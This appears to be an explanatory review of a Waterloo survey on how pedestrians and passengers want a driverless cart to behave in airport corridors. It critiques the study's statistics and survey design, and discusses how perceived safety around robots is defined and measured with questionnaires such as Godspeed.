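Here a is a starting value, b is the amount a behaviour such as stopping adds or subtracts, and c is the amount added or subtracted for being a passenger rather than a pedestrian. The term u is the person's own baseline, high for Ana and low for Ben, and e is what remains unexplained. The model is called "mixed" because it combines effects that are the same for everyone, b and c, with a baseline that varies randomly from person to person. Without u, the analysis would treat Ana's five ratings in scenario 6 as if they came from five different people.

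Golchoubian and colleagues also looked for interactions, where the effect of a behaviour depends on a person's role. For instance, waiting behind a walker might feel safer to the cart's passengers than to the walker.

The six rated scenarios contain 21 pairs of behaviours. Even if people felt equally safe with all of them, testing every pair at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false difference on average. Golchoubian and colleagues had no hypotheses to narrow the comparisons, and they don't report correcting for the number of tests. Results with p-values below 0.001 would survive a correction for 21 tests, but a result just under 0.05 is tentative and needs follow-up. Fox and colleagues, by contrast, registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

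**Ticks.** For scenarios 3, 4 and 7, the researchers used a chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if all the options were equally popular. If 40 people each choose one of four options, the expected count is 10 for each. The test squares the gap between each actual count and 10, divides by 10 and adds up the results. A large total means the differences between the counts are unlikely to be due to chance. When the total was large enough, the researchers compared the options in pairs.

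For scenarios 3 and 4, Golchoubian and colleagues did a thematic analysis of the participants' written explanations. They grouped similar explanations into themes and counted how often each theme came up for each choice. One theme in scenario 4 was the traffic rule that faster vehicles go on the left. The explanations are the only part of the survey that shows why people chose something, and they can reveal whether people had a road in mind. But the themes depend on the judgment of the person grouping the explanations, and the researchers don't report having a second person code them independently.

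### Two questions in one scenario

Scenario 3 is the hardest to interpret because the two roles answered different questions. Pedestrians said what they would do with a cart behind them, while passengers said what they expected the walkers or the cart to do. Most pedestrians chose to step aside and most passengers chose to have the cart stay behind, but the different questions could explain this just as well as the different roles. A polite person might step aside for a cart when walking and also think that the cart should wait.

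The role and the question changed together, so nobody can tell which of them produced the difference, even with a larger sample. The word "expecting" in the passengers' options adds to the difficulty because it can mean either predicting that walker A will move or thinking that A should.

A similar mismatch affects the comparison between people and carts. Participants chose a preferred side for passing another person, but rated how safe they would feel as a cart passed on each side. If they show a clear preference with people and none with carts, the question format might be the reason, because someone who would feel safe either way can still pick a side when asked to choose.

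### More than one tick per person

The ordinary chi-square test assumes that every count comes from a different person. That assumption fails when people tick several options. Golchoubian and colleagues report that some participants chose both left and right in scenario 4. Koziol and Bilder (2014), in *MRCV*, warn that researchers often apply traditional tests to such questions and can get wrong results.

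Cochran's Q test is designed for this kind of data. It records each option as 1 if the person ticked it and 0 if not, and asks whether some options attract more ticks than others. With k options,

Q = (k − 1) × (ΣG² − T²/k) / (T − ΣB²/k)

where G is the number of ticks for an option, B is the number of ticks by a person and T is the total number of ticks. SimFIT's *Cochran Q test*, a tutorial for a statistics program, recommends having at least four options, and at least 24 answers when the number of people is multiplied by the number of options.

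Suppose 40 people answer scenario 7 and each ticks exactly two options. "Follow the group" gets 29 ticks, and opening a passage gets 20 on the left, 17 in the middle and 14 on the right. There are 80 ticks, so the chi-square test expects 20 for each option:

(81 + 0 + 9 + 36) / 20 = 6.3

With four options, the result must exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test finds no clear preference. For Q, the squares of the four totals add up to 1,726, and the squares of the 40 people's two ticks add up to 160:

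Q = 3 × (1,726 − 1,600) / (80 − 40) = 9.45

This is above 7.81, so the preference is significant after all. The chi-square test did not detect it because each person's ticks have to fall on different options, which keeps the totals closer together than they would be if the ticks came from 80 separate people. The two tests give the same answer if everyone ticks exactly one option, but Q is larger whenever some people tick more than one.

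If the Waterloo researchers compared the tick totals in this way, their mistake made the test too conservative. The strong preferences they found would remain significant, but some of the differences they dismissed might be real. Readers can't check this from the published bar charts, which show how many ticks each option received but not which ticks came from the same person.

The pairwise comparisons need a matching correction, which McNemar's test provides by comparing two options using only the people who ticked exactly one of them. *Cochran's Q with Pairwise McNemar for Dichotomous Multiple Responses Data* combines the two tests for survey questions that let people tick several options. To compare pedestrians with passengers, researchers can use the models of Agresti and Liu (1999), which treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question and test all of them together.

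### Smaller faults

Golchoubian and colleagues report 57 people in the pedestrian role and 59 in the passenger role when describing their sample, but their test results for scenario 3 give 59 pedestrians and 57 passengers. This is probably a reporting error. The answers are unlikely to have been swapped, because the two roles had different options and the written reasons fit the roles, with only the pedestrians describing anxiety about being followed. A difference of two people would hardly affect the results.

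Some of the options change two things at once. In scenario 6, the cart either brakes or swerves without slowing down, so people who disliked the swerve may have disliked the cart's failure to slow down. In scenario 9, the cart does slow down as it steers around the child, but the only alternative is a complete stop. The researchers recommend that carts avoid collisions by changing speed rather than path. To support that properly, they would have needed to compare a cart that only slows down with one that slows down by the same amount and also steers wide.

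Golchoubian and colleagues say that in the drawing for scenario 7, the group going the cart's way walks on the left of the corridor. If they mean the cart's left, these pedestrians are on the opposite side from where people in the United States and Canada usually walk, and a respondent who wanted the cart both to follow the group and to keep right had no suitable option.

Finally, every cart in the survey was driverless, so the answers can't show how much the lack of a driver mattered. Golchoubian and colleagues suggest testing this in future work.

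### Scenario 3, corrected

Most of these faults are cheap to fix. A new version of scenario 3 could keep the drawing and add a short description:

"A cart is behind walker A in an airport corridor, moving at A's pace. Two people are coming the other way on A's left, and pylons block the space on A's right. There is no room to overtake yet."

A random draw would make each participant either A or a passenger. A second draw would decide whether the description adds "A person is driving the cart" or "The cart drives itself". Everybody would then answer the same two questions, in random order, and choose one answer to each:

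1. What should A do? *Keep walking; step to the left; step to the right; something else.*
2. What should the cart do until there is room? *Follow A; sound a chime so that A makes way; stop and let A get ahead; something else.*

The made-up percentages below show what the second question adds. In one case the two roles agree, and in the other they don't.

| Answer | Roles agree: pedestrians | Roles agree: passengers | Roles disagree: pedestrians | Roles disagree: passengers |
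| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A should step to one side | 60% | 60% | 60% | 15% |
| The cart should follow A | 80% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

The original survey asked pedestrians roughly the first question and passengers roughly the second. In both cases, it would have found that 60% of pedestrians favoured stepping aside and 80% of passengers favoured following. The cases differ in how pedestrians would answer the second question and how passengers would answer the first, but the survey didn't collect those answers.

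Each person gives one answer per question, so an ordinary chi-square test is enough to compare the roles. Researchers who also want to know everything people would accept could add a choose-all-that-apply question and analyse it with Cochran's Q.

The sample would have to be larger. About 58 people per role are enough to reliably detect a gap of 25 percentage points, such as 60% against 35%. Detecting a gap of 15 points, such as 60% against 45%, takes about 170 per role, or 340 in all. The same 340 people would also be enough to detect a 15-point difference between carts with and without a driver, because half the people in each role would read each description. Testing whether the driver matters more to pedestrians than to passengers would take roughly four times as many people for an effect of the same size.

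## What did people in the survey want the cart to do?

Respondents mostly wanted the cart to wait. They felt much safer when it stopped for a crossing pedestrian or a child than when it steered around them. They also felt safer when it followed a crowd than when it asked people to let it through. Golchoubian and colleagues also concluded that people expect the cart to follow traffic rules around a crowd, but the evidence for this is much weaker.

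The researchers report their safety results as t-values with standard errors. A t-value is the estimated difference between two ratings divided by its standard error, so multiplying the t-value by the standard error gives the difference in points. For stopping compared with steering around a crossing pedestrian, t is 16.36 and the standard error is 0.11, so the difference is 1.8 points on the scale from 1 to 5. The 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, is 1.6 to 2.0.

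| Encounter | Felt safer | Felt less safe | t × standard error | Difference | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting one walker (passengers only) | Pass on the right | Wait for the walker to clear the path | 3.44 × 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 to 1.1 |
| Crowd moving one way | Follow | Ask for a way through | 3.81 × 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| Crossing | Stop | Steer around at the same speed | 16.36 × 0.11 | 1.8 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
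| Crossing | Slow down | Steer around at the same speed | 7.53 × 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Crossing | Go first, with light and sound | Go first, without a signal | 6.82 × 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Turn | Flash lights | Give no signal | 10.84 × 0.14 | 1.5 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Turn | Project the path on the floor | Give no signal | 6.40 × 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 1.2 |
| Child | Stop | Slow down and steer around | 11.05 × 0.13 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 |

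Golchoubian and colleagues round the standard errors to two decimals, so these differences could be off by up to 5%. A bigger limitation is that they don't report the average ratings, so a gap of 1.8 points could separate a cart that felt very safe from one that felt neutral, or a neutral one from a frightening one.

### One pedestrian

Before they saw any drawings of carts, respondents said which side they would choose when meeting another person on foot. If each of the 116 respondents gave one answer, 88 preferred the right, 17 preferred the left and 11 had no preference. Golchoubian and colleagues show the answers in a bar chart, and these counts are calculated from their chi-square value of 94.88. The squares of the three counts must add up to 8,154, and no other three whole numbers that total 116 do this. For overtaking someone on foot, slightly more people chose the left than the right,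 but the difference was not significant.

With a cart, the clear preference for the right disappeared. Respondents in the pedestrian role rated none of the behaviours significantly differently from the others, whether the cart came from the front or from behind. Passengers felt 0.7 points safer passing a walker on the right than waiting for the walker to clear the path, but they did not significantly prefer the right over the left, so they may simply have disliked waiting.

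This doesn't prove that people are indifferent, because the two questions had different formats and the safety ratings were not very precise. If the pedestrians' standard error was close to the passengers' 0.21, only a difference above about 0.4 points would have been significant.

### A cart stuck behind one pedestrian

In this drawing, the cart is behind walker A. Two people are coming the other way on A's left, and there are pylons on A's right. The counts again come from the chi-square values and the order of the bars in Golchoubian and colleagues' charts.

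| Pedestrians: what would you do? | Answers | Passengers: what do you expect? | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 36 | The cart follows A | 47 |
| Move left | 11 | A clears the path | 5 |
| Keep straight | 11 | B and C clear the path | 2 |
| Other | 1 | Other | 3 |

In about 80% of their answers, pedestrians chose to get out of the cart's way. In 82% of theirs, passengers said the cart should stay behind.

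The pedestrians gave 22 reasons for clearing the path, and 13 of these expressed unease. Seven were discomfort or anxiety about having a cart behind them, and six were the risk of it hitting them. The other nine were more like deference, with seven people wanting to let a faster vehicle overtake and two thinking the cart had the right of way. Most of those who explained why they would move right said they didn't want to disturb people coming the other way (14 mentions), while five cited the rule that faster vehicles go on the left. Among those who would keep walking straight, seven said there was no room on either side and only two said they had priority.

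Passengers most often said that following the pedestrian was the safest option (22 mentions). Eleven said the cart shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way, nine said there was no space to do anything else, and six said the pedestrian might not have noticed the cart. Another six said that following bothers no one.

Passengers and pedestrians answered different questions, so they weren't simply disagreeing. But the six passengers who thought following bothers no one were probably wrong, since being followed made several pedestrians want to move. When asked which direction of approach was most worrying, respondents chose "from behind" significantly more often than the front or the side. A cart that waits behind someone may therefore make them move aside even if it gives no signal. The drawings didn't vary the following distance, so it is unknown whether a cart further back would have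 the same effect.

### Crowds

In a corridor where everyone walked the same way as the cart, pedestrians chose the left side for the cart significantly more often than the right (p < 0.01) or the middle (p < 0.001). Passengers also disliked the middle but showed no significant preference between the two sides.

Respondents in the two roles gave a total of 80 reasons for these choices. The most common, with 37 mentions, was the traffic rule that faster vehicles go on the left or overtake there. Seven people who chose the right cited the traffic rule that vehicles keep right. Respondents said 17 times that they disliked having a cart in the middle of the crowd, and three times they compared the left-hand arrangement to a road beside a pavement.

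When a crowd blocked the cart, respondents rated it 0.6 points less safe if it asked for a way through than if it followed the crowd. Pedestrians rated both behaviours about 0.55 points less safe than passengers did (3.07 × 0.18).

On the six extra statements in this scenario, passengers rated asking as more dangerous, less appropriate and less comfortable than following. They also trusted the cart less when it asked, and had not expected it to. Pedestrians hadn't expected it either, but their ratings on the other five statements did not differ significantly between a cart that asked and one that followed. So the main objection to asking came from the passengers rather than the pedestrians. The survey could have missed small differences in the pedestrians' ratings, but there is no sign that they found being asked much worse than being followed.

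Pedestrians also gave following significantly lower scores than passengers did on every statement except the one about whether the cart was aware of them. Two of those statements are negative, including "I think this behaviour is dangerous", and Golchoubian and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the scores for these. If they didn't, pedestrians found following less comfortable than passengers did but also less dangerous, which seems unlikely.

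In the corridor with people walking both ways, respondents in both roles strongly preferred the cart to follow the group walking in the same direction. They chose this significantly more often than opening a passage on the left, on the right or in the middle (p < 0.001 for each), and showed no significant preference among the three passages.

### A crossing, a turn and a child

Respondents rated stopping for a crossing pedestrian 1.8 points safer than steering around them, and slowing down 0.8 points safer than steering. This implies that they rated stopping about one point safer than slowing down, though Golchoubian and colleagues don't report that comparison. Both are ways of yielding, but a pedestrian in front of a slowing cart still has to guess whether it will slow enough.

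When the cart went first, announcing this with light and sound raised its rating by about three-quarters of a point. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the survey, because the cart makes the same move in both versions. The researchers don't report how going first with a signal compares with yielding, so it's unclear whether people are happy for a cart to go first as long as it signals.

Signals also raised ratings when the cart turned, by 1.5 points for flashing lights and 0.9 for a path projected onto the floor. Passengers rated the lights 0.62 points higher than the projection (4.43 × 0.14), but pedestrians' ratings of the two did not differ significantly.

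These numbers suggest that the two main results apply to passengers only. Before rounding, the main results are 1.52 and 0.90, a gap that is also 0.62. If they were averages over both roles, and pedestrians saw little difference between the two signals, the gap would be about half as large. The standard error is 0.14 in all three comparisons, but it should be smaller for an average over twice as many people. Golchoubian and colleagues present the results as general, but they may not have reported how much the signals help pedestrians, the people a turn signal is mainly for.

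Respondents rated stopping 1.4 points safer than slowing down and steering around when a child was roaming in front of the cart, and about 1.5 points more intelligent. When the cart stopped, passengers felt about 0.45 points safer than pedestrians did. At the end of the survey, the most common general concern was children, followed by people not hearing the cart approach, and then older adults and people with disabilities.

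### How well do the results support the five tentative norms?

Golchoubian and colleagues draw five "tentative norms" from these results as suggestions for navigation software. They say participants in both roles perceived these behaviours as safer. That can't be right for the first two norms, which rest mainly on the scenarios where participants ticked preferences without rating safety.

The survey only weakly supports the idea that a cart should overtake a crowd on the left and pass an oncoming crowd on the right. The support for overtaking on the left comes from the pedestrians' answers about the one-way corridor and from the written reasons. Passing on the right has almost no support. The survey asked about a cart facing an oncoming crowd only in the two-way corridor, and respondents there didn't prefer the right to the left. Their strong preference for passing on the right was about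 two people on foot.

**The cart should keep its path separate from pedestrians as far as possible.** The survey gives this norm moderate support. The middle of the corridor was unpopular in both roles, and respondents gave reasons that fit the norm, such as lowering the risk of hitting someone. But those answers all concern one drawing, which didn't offer the option of following the crowd. In the two-way corridor, where respondents could choose that option, they strongly preferred it, even though a cart moving along with a group is hardly separate from it.

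An experiment with a real vehicle gives this norm some independent support. In *Evaluating the comfort of robot paths in varying-width corridors* (Ohnishi, Beraldo and Takahashi, 2026), 35 students in Japan rode a self-driving wheelchair and also watched it from a fixed spot. In both roles, they mostly ranked a straight path along a wall as the most comfortable. However, they may have liked that path because it was straight rather than because it left the middle free.

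The survey strongly supports having the cart signal its intent, but only weakly supports any particular sound or visual signal. Signals improved ratings by large amounts in both drawn scenarios that tested them. But the crossing scenario combined light with sound, and the turn scenario used only visual signals, so no result shows the effect of sound alone. The drawings also told respondents what each signal meant, whereas people who see a flashing light in a terminal get no explanation.

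People who have met real driverless shuttles want similar information. Merat, Louw and colleagues surveyed 664 people at shuttle trials in France, Switzerland and Greece for *What externally presented information do VRUs require* (VRUs are vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians). For a street without lane markings, respondents gave an importance rating of about 4 out of 5 to knowing whether the shuttle was turning or stopping.

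**Carts should avoid collisions by changing speed instead of swerving.** The support for this norm is moderate. It includes the largest effect in the survey, but neither drawing isolates the effect of steering. The child scenario comes closer, since the cart slowed down as it steered and still scored 1.4 points below stopping. The norm also groups slowing with stopping, although respondents rated them about a point apart.

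**Stop completely for a child who is running about.** This has the best support of the five. The effect is large for both safety and intelligence, and it fits what people said worried them most. But respondents chose between only two behaviours. Nobody asked them how long the cart should wait, or whether it should stop for every child in a busy mall, and passengers might have been less willing to accept long or frequent stops.

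### Do people expect traffic rules?

Golchoubian and colleagues' main conclusion is that people expect the cart to follow common traffic rules when it interacts with a group, even in a place with no lanes or signs. Four of the drawings can be used to test this, because in those a traffic rule predicts which side people should prefer.

| Encounter | Side under the traffic rule | Pedestrians | Passengers |
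| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overtaking one walker | Left | No significant preference | No significant preference |
| Meeting one walker | Right | No significant preference | No significant preference |
| Driving through a one-way crowd | Left | Left | No significant preference |
| Driving through a two-way crowd | Right | No significant preference among passages | No significant preference among passages |

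Only one of the eight results matches the rule. In the two-way corridor, the most popular choice may even have gone against it, because the group that respondents wanted the cart to follow was on the left of the drawing.

The researchers explain the pattern by saying that traffic rules matter with several pedestrians but not with one. But people rated safety for both single-walker drawings and ticked what they preferred for both crowd drawings, so the type of question changed along with the size of the crowd. The question format alone could therefore be a simpler explanation for the one-way crowd result.

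In the two drawings where people rated how safe each side felt, the side made no significant difference. Those ratings therefore don't support the researchers' suggestion that following traffic rules can make the cart feel safer.

The written reasons are better evidence for the headline than the choices are. In the one-way corridor, 44 of the 80 reasons cited a traffic rule, which the survey had not suggested. But those 44 came from at most 38% of the sample, and they didn't all favor the same side, since 37 used one rule to justify the left and seven used another to justify the right. Golchoubian and colleagues reasonably suggest that the seven thought of the cart as an oncoming vehicle rather than an overtaking one.

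People mentioned traffic much less when the question was who should wait. Of the 64 reasons passengers gave for staying behind walker A, only four were about waiting for the left side to clear. Three were that the cart should act as a pedestrian would, and three were that pedestrians have priority. A polite walker would also follow a slower person, as would a machine that must always give way, so the choice to stay behind doesn't show that anyone was thinking of a road.

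When people think about where in a corridor a cart should drive, many seem to apply the road rule that faster traffic goes on the left. The survey doesn't show that they want the cart to behave like road traffic in general.

### Where might the preference for the left come from?

Golchoubian and colleagues think people apply habits from the road, because vehicles in terminals are new to them and roads are the most familiar place to encounter a vehicle. Their data give this some support. Respondents had no clear preference for a side when overtaking another person on foot, but those in the pedestrian role did have one when a cart drove through a crowd. The researchers suggest that speed explains the difference, since two people on foot move at similar speeds and the rule about faster traffic doesn't apply to them.

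A rule from walking doesn't explain people's preference for the cart very well, because the North Americans in the Waterloo survey were nearly evenly split on which side to overtake on foot. Pedestrians elsewhere can favor one side. Zanlungo, Ikeda and Kanda (2012), in *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model to Obtain Realistic Macroscopic Velocity and Density Pedestrian Distributions*, used laser sensors to track people in an underground passage in Osaka and found that they kept left and tended to overtake on the right, as Japanese vehicles do. A rule from moving walkways, where people often stand on the right and walk on the left, might explain the survey preference better.

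People don't always walk on the same side that they drive on. *Experimental study of the behavioural mechanisms underlying self-organization in human crowds* (2009) notes that pedestrians in parts of Britain keep right although vehicles keep left. It suggests that people settle on a side because avoiding each other is easier when both favour the same one, and that others pick up the habit by imitation. Driving may still have a small influence. In *An investigation of left/right driving rules on deviations while walking* (2017), Thomas, Churches and colleagues asked people to walk through the middle of an opening. The 34 Swiss participants drifted significantly to the right, while the 36 Australians, who drive on the left, did not. National differences in gait could also have contributed, since the Australians swayed more.

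People may also care more about having space than about any rule. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, watched people meet driverless pods travelling at about 9 mph in a shared space in London. When a pod came towards them, 65% moved to the right and 30% to the left, although British traffic keeps left. The layout of the path mattered more, with 82% moving towards the open side and 14% towards the side with a construction hoarding. This could explain why the Waterloo respondents disliked a cart in the middle of a crowd. It doesn't explain why pedestrians in that survey preferred the left to the right, unless something in the drawing made the left look roomier.

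Local road rules seem to matter in some shared places. Hulse cites observations of shared paths in Australia, where 88% of pedestrians kept left when a cyclist came towards them and 82% did so when one came from behind. Cyclists mostly passed on the pedestrians' right. A cart, like a bicycle, moves faster than the people around it, so these observations are some evidence for Golchoubian and colleagues' explanation.

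The survey could also have made people think of a road. Its instructions described an electric vehicle and gave its top speed, and a corridor drawn from above looks a lot like a diagram of a street. The researchers doubt whether the sketches made people imagine a truly unstructured place. Such cues can change people's answers. Merat and colleagues showed respondents photographs of the same kind of street with and without a marked lane for the shuttle. When there was a lane, more people gave the shuttle priority and fewer claimed it for themselves. If the Waterloo drawings looked like roads, people in a real terminal might think less about traffic than the respondents did.

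The most plausible of these explanations is that people applied their road habits to the cart, mainly because so many gave a traffic rule as their reason. But people in the United States and Canada keep right both on foot and in vehicles, so it is hard to tell from a survey there which habit an answer reflects. London would be a better place to ask. Vehicles there overtake on the right, but *Collective Information Processing and Pattern Formation in swarms, flocks and crowds* (2010) describes a London crowd that tended to keep right, which would leave the left free for overtaking. The side on which Londoners wanted a cart to overtake would therefore probably show whether they were thinking of the road (right) or of how people walk (left).

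## What is perceived safety, and how well do questionnaires measure it?

The safety ratings in the Waterloo survey come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which measures perceived safety with three pairs of words. The ratings for stopping and for steering around a pedestrian, for example, differ by 1.8 points. Whether such a gap reflects a difference in perceived safety depends on what feeling safe means and how well the word pairs capture it.

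Researchers have no common definition of perceived safety. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Rubagotti, Tusseyeva and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 114 papers and found the same idea called "psychological safety", "mental safety" and "subjective safety". Many of the papers studied a related concept instead, most often comfort.

Some definitions of perceived safety are about the absence of fear. Rubagotti and colleagues cite one that describes mental safety as feeling neither fear nor surprise towards a robot. Other definitions require a positive feeling. *Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2022) cites a study of automated cars that describes perceived safety as an atmosphere in which the people on board can relax and feel comfortable.

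In *The Perceived Danger (PD) Scale*, Molan, McCurry and colleagues (2025) start from expected harm. They define perceived danger as anticipating that a real or imagined encounter will have harmful consequences. They don't consider it the exact opposite of perceived safety, because people rarely think about feeling safe until they begin to feel unsafe.

Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009) introduced the Godspeed scales in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*. Their definition of perceived safety covers both how dangerous the user thinks the robot is and how comfortable the user feels.

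These definitions can classify the same person's reaction to a cart differently. Suppose a cart passes three people in a terminal. A cleaner who has seen it pass many times is sure it won't hit her and isn't afraid, but she hates how close it comes. An engineer who knows that its sensors miss low objects stays calm, yet thinks an accident is quite likely. A man wearing headphones never notices it. The cleaner counts as feeling safe unless the definition includes comfort, and the engineer does unless it includes expected harm. None of the definitions would count the man with the headphones as feeling unsafe, even if the cart missed him by a hand's width.

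Researchers also disagree about whether alertness is a sign of feeling safe. Akalin and colleagues quote a definition of mental safety, from work on factory robots, that includes heightened vigilance about the robot's movements, provided the robot causes no fear or shock. Molan and colleagues treat vigilance as a sign of perceived danger. A pedestrian who calmly watches a cart would therefore count as feeling safer on the first view and less safe on the second.

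### Six influences on feeling safe

Akalin and colleagues' work points to six factors that affect how safe people feel around a robot. The cart examples here are hypothetical.

| Factor | How it could make people feel less safe near a cart |
| --- | --- |
| Context of use | The same cart drives past a playground instead of an empty gate |
| Comfort | It hums loudly just behind someone's back |
| Experience and familiarity | A traveller has never seen a vehicle without a driver |
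| Predictability and transparency | It stops for a child behind a pillar, and the passengers can't see why |
| Sense of control | A passenger can't find a stop button, or a walker is caught between the cart and a wall |
| Trust | It failed to notice someone's suitcase a minute ago |

They tested some of these in an experiment in which 27 young adults each sat and played a quiz with Pepper, a 120 cm tall humanoid robot. The game began normally. In later rounds, they had the robot make rude comments to reduce comfort, move oddly to seem unpredictable, come within about 0.6 metres and keep demanding answers to reduce participants' sense of control, or stop responding and mark correct answers wrong to reduce trust.

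Perceived safety averaged 3.70 on a scale from 1 to 5 in the normal round. It fell to 2.97 when the robot kept demanding answers and 2.90 when it malfunctioned, and both drops were statistically significant. The robot's rude comments (3.34) and odd movements (3.54) did not lower it significantly. One participant said she felt trapped when the robot came close because she was sitting down and couldn't back away, which is similar to the position of a passenger on a moving cart.

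Perceived safety correlated with comfort at 0.78, with sense of control at 0.72 and with trust at 0.67 (1 is a perfect correlation). Some of this agreement was inevitable because the questionnaire's items overlapped with those other measures. Its eight items included uncomfortable/comfortable, lack in control/in control and unreliable/reliable, so participants were partly answering the same questions twice. The normal round also always came first, so the length of the session, which lasted up to an hour, may explain some of the drop.

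The odd movements had surprisingly little effect, even though they included driving up to the participant with an alarming sound. Akalin and colleagues think people tolerated them because they were brief and didn't interfere with the quiz. People may be less forgiving of a cart that swerves unexpectedly, because swerving interferes with its main task, driving.

### The Godspeed items one by one

The Godspeed safety scale is the most common questionnaire for measuring perceived safety in robotics, according to Molan and colleagues. *Godspeed Questionnaire Series* (Bartneck, 2023) reports that researchers have translated the series into 19 languages. The safety scale begins with the instruction "Please rate your emotional state on these scales", followed by three pairs of words, each marking the ends of a five-point scale.

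**Anxious (1) to relaxed (5)** comes closest to the definition based on fear. But a passenger about to miss a flight will be anxious however well the cart drives.

**Agitated (1) to calm (5)** is nearly the same question as the previous one, but it may also measure annoyance, such as a passenger's irritation when the cart crawls behind a slow walker.

The item **quiescent (1) to surprised (5)** fits poorly with the others. "Quiescent" is a rare word for still or inactive, and it isn't the opposite of surprised. Surprise can also be pleasant, so a pedestrian who is delighted that the cart unexpectedly stopped for her gets a lower safety score for being surprised.

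None of the three is about the chance of getting hurt, although Bartneck and colleagues' definition includes the perceived level of danger.

The Waterloo researchers reversed the surprise score before averaging the three scores. This table shows how forgetting this step changes the average.

| Person | Relaxed | Calm | Surprised | Average, reversed | Average, not reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
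| Fairly calm | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| As calm as possible | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| As frightened as possible | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Without the reversal, the gap between the calmest and the most frightened person shrinks from 4 points to 1.3. If a cart's behaviour changes all three answers by the same amount, the average changes by only a third as much, so a 1.8-point effect would appear as 0.6 points.

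The order of the words in each pair also affects scoring. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale*, a page in an online collection of questionnaires about robots, lists the second pair as agitated/calm, but Rubagotti and colleagues list it as calm/agitated. Anyone using Rubagotti and colleagues' version has to reverse the scores for two items instead of one.

### Do the three answers belong together?

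Averaging several answers makes sense only if they measure roughly the same thing. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly people's answers to the items rise and fall together. For K items, the formula is

α = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is. If people who feel relaxed also tend to feel calm, high answers add up to very high totals and low answers to very low ones. The totals then vary much more than the separate items do, and alpha approaches 1. If high answers on one item go with low answers on another, they cancel out in the total, and alpha can be negative.

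Here are made-up answers from four pedestrians.

| | Relaxed | Calm | Surprised | Total, not reversed | Total, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 15 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Carl | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Dina | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Variance | 1.25 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 4.25 | 13.25 |

The item variances add up to 5.25 whether or not the researchers reverse the surprise item. With the reversal, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.25/13.25) = 0.91. Without it, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 5.25/4.25) = −0.35. A negative alpha is a good warning that someone has scored an item backwards.

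Under a common rule of thumb, 0.7 is acceptable and anything below 0.5 is unacceptable, according to *Influences of Human Demographics, Brand Familiarity and Security Backgrounds on Homograph Recognition* (2019), a study of lookalike web addresses.

The internal consistency of the Godspeed safety items has varied between studies. In *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving*, Schulz, Holthaus and colleagues (2020) had 38 people help a wheeled robot collect cups in a house, and found an alpha of 0.63. In *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024) had 32 people talk to a robot and to text and voice versions of the same AI system. They first got an alpha of −0.27, then realised that the surprise item was scored in the opposite direction to the others. Reversing it raised alpha to 0.72. Molan and colleagues showed the same videos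 of robots to two groups, and found an alpha of 0.82 in the group of 104 people and 0.71 in the group of 124.

The scale usually just reaches the acceptable range when researchers score it properly. Kim and colleagues dropped it even after correcting the scoring because they thought its items fitted the idea of perceived safety poorly.

Scores on the surprise item often differ from those on the other two. In Schulz and colleagues' experiment, participants averaged between 4.07 and 4.30 for relaxed and calm, but 3.47 to 3.57 for the reversed surprise item. *Integrating Perceptions*, by Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), reports a similar gap. Its robot was closer to a cart than those in the other studies here because it carried people. It transported 31 participants, as if they were casualties, while 30 others stood and watched. The watchers averaged 4.19 for relaxed, 4.34 for calm and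 3.49 for the reversed surprise item. A lower average doesn't in itself reduce alpha, but it suggests that people can be surprised without feeling afraid.

An average can also hide opposite changes. When Schulz and colleagues' robot sped up and slowed down more gradually, the score for "calm" rose from 4.12 to 4.30, while the score for "relaxed" fell from 4.20 to 4.07. The overall average rose only from 3.93 to 3.98. The changes in the two items could be due to chance, but readers would not see them in a paper that reported only the average.

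A high alpha would not prove that a scale measures safety, because people's answers to three questions about irritation could also agree perfectly with each other. To test whether a scale measures safety, researchers have to compare its scores with something else, such as which of several robots people consider the most dangerous. The HRI Scale Database gives the Godspeed series only 23% on its checklist for how well developers documented and tested a scale, partly because the Godspeed paper reported no test of validity. (The page ticks four of 13 checks, which would be 31%.) Two well-known alternatives score much higher: the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which includes items on discomfort, gets 85%, and the General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale gets 100%. However, the latter measures general attitudes, not reactions to one encounter.

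### The Perceived Danger scale

Molan and colleagues developed their scale in four experiments because they found no properly tested questionnaire for perceived danger from robots.

The researchers wrote 22 candidate questions and gave them to 340 people online. Each person watched one of four videos, one of which showed a four-legged robot rounding a corner towards somebody. They answered as if they were the person in the video, on a six-point scale from "not at all" to "extremely". The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. This produced four groups, and they kept the three strongest questions in each.

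| Component | The three questions are about |
| --- | --- |
| Affective states | How nervous, anxious and stressed you would feel |
| Physical vulnerability | How exposed to injury you would be, how severely you might be injured, and how likely the robot was to cause pain |
| Ominousness | How menacing, threatening and intimidating the robot was |
| Cognitive readiness | How alert, vigilant and cautious you would be |

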